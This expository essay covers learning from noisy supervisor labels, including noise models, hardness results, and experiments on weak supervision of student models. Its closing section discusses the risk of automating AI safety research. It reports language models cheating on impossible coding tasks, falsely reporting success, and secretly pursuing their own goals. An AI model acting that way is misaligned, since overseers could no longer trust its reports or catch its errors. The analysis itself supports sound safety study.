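Training on all three bands does no better on average than training on easy questions and guessing at the rest. If training on easy questions helps at all with harder ones, using only the easy labels is better than using all three bands. Adding the medium labels is better still, because they are noisy but right more often than wrong. But to know which labels to leave out, the experimenter has to know where the supervisor's accuracy falls below 50%, and she can't learn that from the labels alone.

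The result also depends on what the student can represent. Suppose the student can't tell the bands apart and must apply either the true rule or its exact reverse to every question. Two thirds of the labels are correct, so it adopts the true rule and scores 100% in every band, including the hard one. Being unable to tell the bands apart protects the student here, although it made the supervisor's rule seem to change in the earlier example. With equal numbers of easy and medium questions, the student keeps the true rule until hard questions make up about 68% of the training set. Beyond that, most labels are wrong and the student adopts the reverse rule.

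Zhu and colleagues measure how much a noisy label reveals about the truth with a quantity they call relative signal strength. When a yes/no question has a definite answer, it equals

signal strength = (probability of a correct label - 1/2) / (1/2)

or zero if that is negative. The easy, medium and hard bands have signal strengths of 0.9, 0.4 and 0. In their bounds, the error that comes from having limited data is proportional to one over the signal strength and to one over the square root of the number of labels. By that measure, medium questions need about five times as many labels as easy ones for the same assurance.

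More labels don't help in the hard band. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a third of yes/no questions carry no usable signal, no learning method can guarantee, without further assumptions, an error rate less than one sixth above the best possible. Simply training on the labels can produce an error rate as much as one third above the best possible, as it does in the table. Assuming that learning carries over from easy questions could allow a method to beat this limit, because the assumption links the answers in one band to those in another.

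The same paper has an encouraging estimate from real human labels. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, 40% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the label people are most likely to give is wrong for at most about 4% of the photographs. A simple classifier trained on the faulty labels, using features from an existing image model, reached 95.7% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues inferred the 4% from classifiers, not from repeated labels on each photograph. People also recognise most of the objects in these photographs easily, so the result is weak evidence about research proofs.

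### Massart noise

Learning theorists call the condition in the easy and medium bands Massart noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label may vary from problem to problem but never exceeds a ceiling below one half. In *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) place it between two older models, random classification noise and the agnostic model. Every label has the same chance of being wrong under random classification noise, while an adversary in the agnostic model can choose a fixed share of the labels to corrupt.

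An adversary that can choose which 30% of the labels to corrupt can reverse every label on the hardest 30% of problems. Massart noise with a 30% ceiling is equivalent to picking 30% of the examples at random and letting the adversary corrupt any of those. The adversary can then make labels less accurate on hard problems than on easy ones, but it can't make the wrong answer more likely than the right one on any problem. A supervisor whose accuracy falls smoothly from 95% to 70% satisfies the Massart condition, but one whose accuracy falls to 35% does not.

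*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) sets out general conditions under which the best prediction of the noisy label is also the best prediction of the true one. Under those conditions, the data contain enough information to find the right answer, but a fast algorithm may not find it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues study halfspaces, rules that separate yes from no with a straight line or a flat surface. When the noise ceiling is 30%, their algorithm can guarantee a rule that disagrees with little more than 30% of the labels. If half the questions are easy and half medium, the true rule disagrees with only 17.5% of the labels. Each wrong answer on a medium question adds only 0.4 expected disagreements, so the guarantee allows a student that is wrong on about 31% of all the questions. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) shows that efficient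 algorithms can't do much better in the worst case, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem called Learning with Errors is hard. Training on real data may go much better than these worst cases.

Zhu and colleagues show that if every question has one definite answer, a student can learn the truth from the labels only if the correct answer is the most likely label on each question. In principle, a student can therefore learn the truth from four-option labels that are wrong almost 75% of the time, or ten-option labels that are wrong almost 90% of the time. A labeler who is right 34% of the time meets this condition if the errors split evenly among the wrong options, but not if 40% of the labels go to one wrong option.

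The condition is stricter for questions with more than one defensible answer. Suppose careful readers split 50/45/5 among three answers, and labelers mistake the first answer for the second 20% of the time. The first then gets 40% of the labels and the second gets 55%, so their order flips even though each answer is usually labeled correctly. Zhu and colleagues prove that only noise spread evenly over the wrong options is safe for every such split.

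Learning also becomes computationally harder with three or more options. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (2025) proves that with as few as three labels, a broad class of algorithms can need an impractical amount of computation to find the best linear rule. This holds even when the correct label is the most likely one by a clear margin and the algorithm is given the error rates.

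### A smooth decline with random errors

If accuracy declines smoothly and the errors are scattered, covariate shift describes the move from easy to hard problems better than concept shift does. The supervisor still makes mistakes, but the correct answer is still the most likely label on every problem, so a student with enough labels can learn it despite the errors. Labels on hard problems are therefore worth collecting, though it takes more of them to get the same amount of information.

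To refute this account, an experimenter would need hard problems with many independent labels each, on which the most common label is wrong more often than expected by chance. The Mathematical Association of America's contest records contain such problems. On 12 of 125 questions, a wrong option was more popular than the right one by at least five percentage points, so the students' errors were not purely random overall, though they may have been on most of the questions.

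The account would also fail if the same supervisor labeled the same problems differently in an easy batch than in a hard one. Something like this happened when online workers judged whether one sentence implied another. Their labels differed between the two batches in a way that problem difficulty can't explain, though a different mix of workers could.

### A threshold

A single function with a step in it can produce a sudden drop in accuracy, even though the drop looks more like a change of rule. If the assistant can follow algebra but not measure theory, her q may be 95% correct on one side of the boundary and 50% on the other without ever changing. The move between problems is then still covariate shift. If she is guessing beyond the boundary, her labels there contain no signal, and the student has to rely entirely on generalizing from the easier side.

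Concept shift is the better description if something outside x changed at the threshold. She might have stopped checking steps because her time ran out, or her calculator might not handle the new notation. To test this, an experimenter can take problems from just beyond the drop and present them again among easier ones, with the original time and tools. If she does better this time, her rule depended on the conditions; otherwise, the difficulty of the problems is the more likely cause.

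The available evidence gives little support for sharp thresholds. Contest accuracy declined unevenly but without a convincing break, and model verifiers accepted a steadily smaller share of correct answers as problems got harder. Both findings are averages, which can hide individual thresholds.

### Systematic error

When the supervisor's most common label is wrong, the concept shift between q and p changes which answer the student learns. The supervisor may still apply the same rule to easy and hard problems, in which case covariate shift correctly describes her labels but doesn't account for the student's wrong answers. In the three-band example, a student that perfectly predicts the supervisor's most common label in every band gets every hard question wrong.

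A systematic error may also come from a simple rule that fits both easy and hard labels. Suppose the assistant accepts any proof that looks professional, and on easy problems 98% of professional-looking proofs are correct and 98% of the others are wrong. The rules "accept what is correct" and "accept what looks professional" then disagree on only about 20 of every 1,000 easy proofs, so a student trained only on easy labels could learn either one. If it learns the second, covariate shift alone can reveal the mistake, because the rules disagree more often on hard problems. Adding the assistant's hard labels would push the student toward judging by appearance. It would help more to add easy proofs on which the rules disagree, such as untidy correct ones and polished wrong ones, and to check their labels carefully.

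To overturn a claim of systematic error, one needs answers from outside the group of labelers, because noisy labels alone may not identify the best classifier. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that, when the error rates are unknown, they do so only if there are two balanced classes. Formal proofs, later experiments or specialists with different training can supply the outside answers. If these usually match the original majority on hard problems, the errors were mostly random. Otherwise, the outside answers need checking too, because they might share a different mistake.

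### Wrong answers with mostly correct steps

Experiments by He and colleagues seem to contradict the three-band example, because a student model learned a lot from solutions whose final answers were nearly all wrong. They took an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on easier mathematics and trained it further on either full solutions to hard problems, which averaged 13 steps, or solutions to the sub-problems, which averaged six. Training on full solutions with 90% wrong final answers gave accuracy on MATH about 11 percentage points higher than training on sub-problem solutions with 10% wrong answers. For students trained on full solutions, accuracy on MATH varied by only 4.6 points as the share of wrong final answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

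The contradiction mostly disappears if each step, rather than the final answer, is treated as the label. In this kind of training, the student imitates every line of a solution, and a solution with one early error can still contain a dozen sound steps. Of the five supervising models, GPT-4o mini had the smallest share of faulty steps. Its solutions were more useful for training than Llama-3-70B's, even when all of its final answers were wrong and 18% of Llama-3-70B's were right.

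Only an early version of Command-R got more than half of its steps wrong. Its hard solutions were worse than sub-problem solutions on four of the five tests. This is roughly what we would expect from the condition for yes/no labels, but the evidence comes from one model, and the step error rates come from small samples. A step is also not a yes/no label, so one half is not a special threshold for steps.

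The results favour covering hard problems over keeping labels accurate, at least when the mistakes are slight. Some of the advantage may come from length, since a student trained on six-step solutions gets little practice at 13-step ones. The student may also have been learning how to lay out mathematics it already partly knew, in which case wrong answers would do less harm than if it were learning something new. He et al. often got their best results by adding sub-problem solutions to the hard ones. With 50% wrong answers on the hard problems and 10% on the sub-problems, the average over the five tests was 36.0%, compared with 35.4% for the hard solutions alone, a gain small enough to be chance.

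### Noise that stays below one half

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) deliberately made labels less reliable on difficult examples. He used a simple linear classifier and three public two-class data sets, on breast cancer, banknotes and telescope readings. He scored each example's difficulty by a separate model's uncertainty about its class. For a given average noise rate, he either flipped every label with the same probability or raised the probability with difficulty, keeping it below 45%. For example, if noise rises with difficulty and averages 20%, and the average difficulty is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the easiest labels flip about 10% of the time and the hardest about 43%.

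The study compared uncertainty sampling, in which the classifier requests labels for the examples it is least sure of, with choosing examples at random. Uncertainty sampling should do worse when difficult examples are labeled less accurately, because it requests more of them. On the breast cancer data, difficulty-dependent noise reduced its advantage over random selection by about one percentage point more than uniform noise did at six of eight noise rates. On the other two data sets, whether the noise depended on difficulty made no reliable difference.

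Uy then asked whether errors near the boundary between classes do extra harm, or whether uncertainty sampling just collects more errors. He raised the uniform noise until it produced about the same share of wrong labels, on average, as the difficulty-dependent noise. The difficulty-dependent noise was then not reliably more harmful, and on the telescope data it was slightly less harmful at two noise rates.

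This is consistent with the covariate-shift account of random error, in which noisy labels make learning less efficient without changing the answer. The experiment can't test the account of systematic error, because it was designed so that the most likely label was correct on every example. Letting the flip rate rise to 65% on the hardest examples would test that account with almost no change to the experiment. But the experiment would also need a flexible classifier, because a linear one might be unable to reproduce a small pocket of reversed labels.

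### Errors that the student can't absorb

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a precise version of this point for linear learners and squared error. They divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest case,

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

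In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures fit a supervisor error with components of 4 and 1, and a student that would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the small component, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the large one.

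Labeling accuracy can therefore rank supervisors wrongly. In a simulated group of supervisors, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic, so they don't show how large the difference is in practice. Their theory also assumes the student's features stay fixed, but a large language model can change its features during training and so absorb errors it couldn't represent at first.

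They also prove that unlabeled problems can't show whether training on weak labels will help. They construct two worlds in which the problems, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but training on a given supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. Telling the two worlds apart requires some correct labels, which nobody has for hard research questions.

### The argument that research errors are systematic

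Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research is a case of this kind. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe to use. Even if the agents don't intend to sabotage anything, their work could look convincing but contain errors that reviewers consistently miss.

Their reasoning starts from what researchers can measure. Nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so researchers study substitutes such as honesty tests and smaller models with deliberately planted faults. Someone then has to judge how well each result applies to the real system. If human judgment on such questions is usually wrong in the same direction, agents that learn from it will repeat the mistake. Training for approval will also remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. Some errors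 may be unlike any that people make, and some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

Combining results adds another problem, because papers can share the same source of error. Suppose ten papers each have a 30% chance of missing that a model secretly pursues its own goals. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten miss the problem, the chance is at least 10%. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident, even if each paper reports its own uncertainty correctly.

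In the notation above, the claim is that q favours the wrong verdict on some of the questions that matter most. The argument makes this plausible but doesn't show how often it happens. Bowkis and colleagues define the tasks they worry about as ones on which human judgment is "systematically flawed", but we don't know how much of safety research consists of such tasks. They cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, and language models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or falsely report success. The physicists shared their mistake for decades. The models' failures show that errors become more common on hard tasks, but people caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

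The strongest reply is that the supervisor's rule can change. Physicists abandoned the aether after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects such errors in most fields. Reviewers can also divide a hard judgment into easier ones. Suppose three independent reviewers decide by majority vote whether each step of a 20-step argument is sound, and each reviewer is right about each step 95% of the time. They will catch a single flawed step about 99% of the time and raise a false objection to at least one of the other steps about 13% of the time. The solutions from He and colleagues had mostly sound steps but wrong final answers, which suggests that work that fails as a whole can still be largely checkable in parts.

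Bowkis and colleagues answer that safety research may not get a second chance, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Dividing the work helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. Experts still disagree about some pieces, such as how relevant an experiment on a small faulty model is to a much larger one. If the reviewers share a misconception about one of these, voting will confirm the error.

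The disagreement is therefore about whether errors are still systematic after reviewers have divided the work, argued about it and run what tests they safely can. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on research problems that have since been solved. Reviewers would judge the evidence that was available before the answer was known, and the experimenter would record how often their majority was wrong at each level of difficulty. The test would probably underestimate how often reviewers are wrong on open problems, because solved problems are likely to be easier to check.
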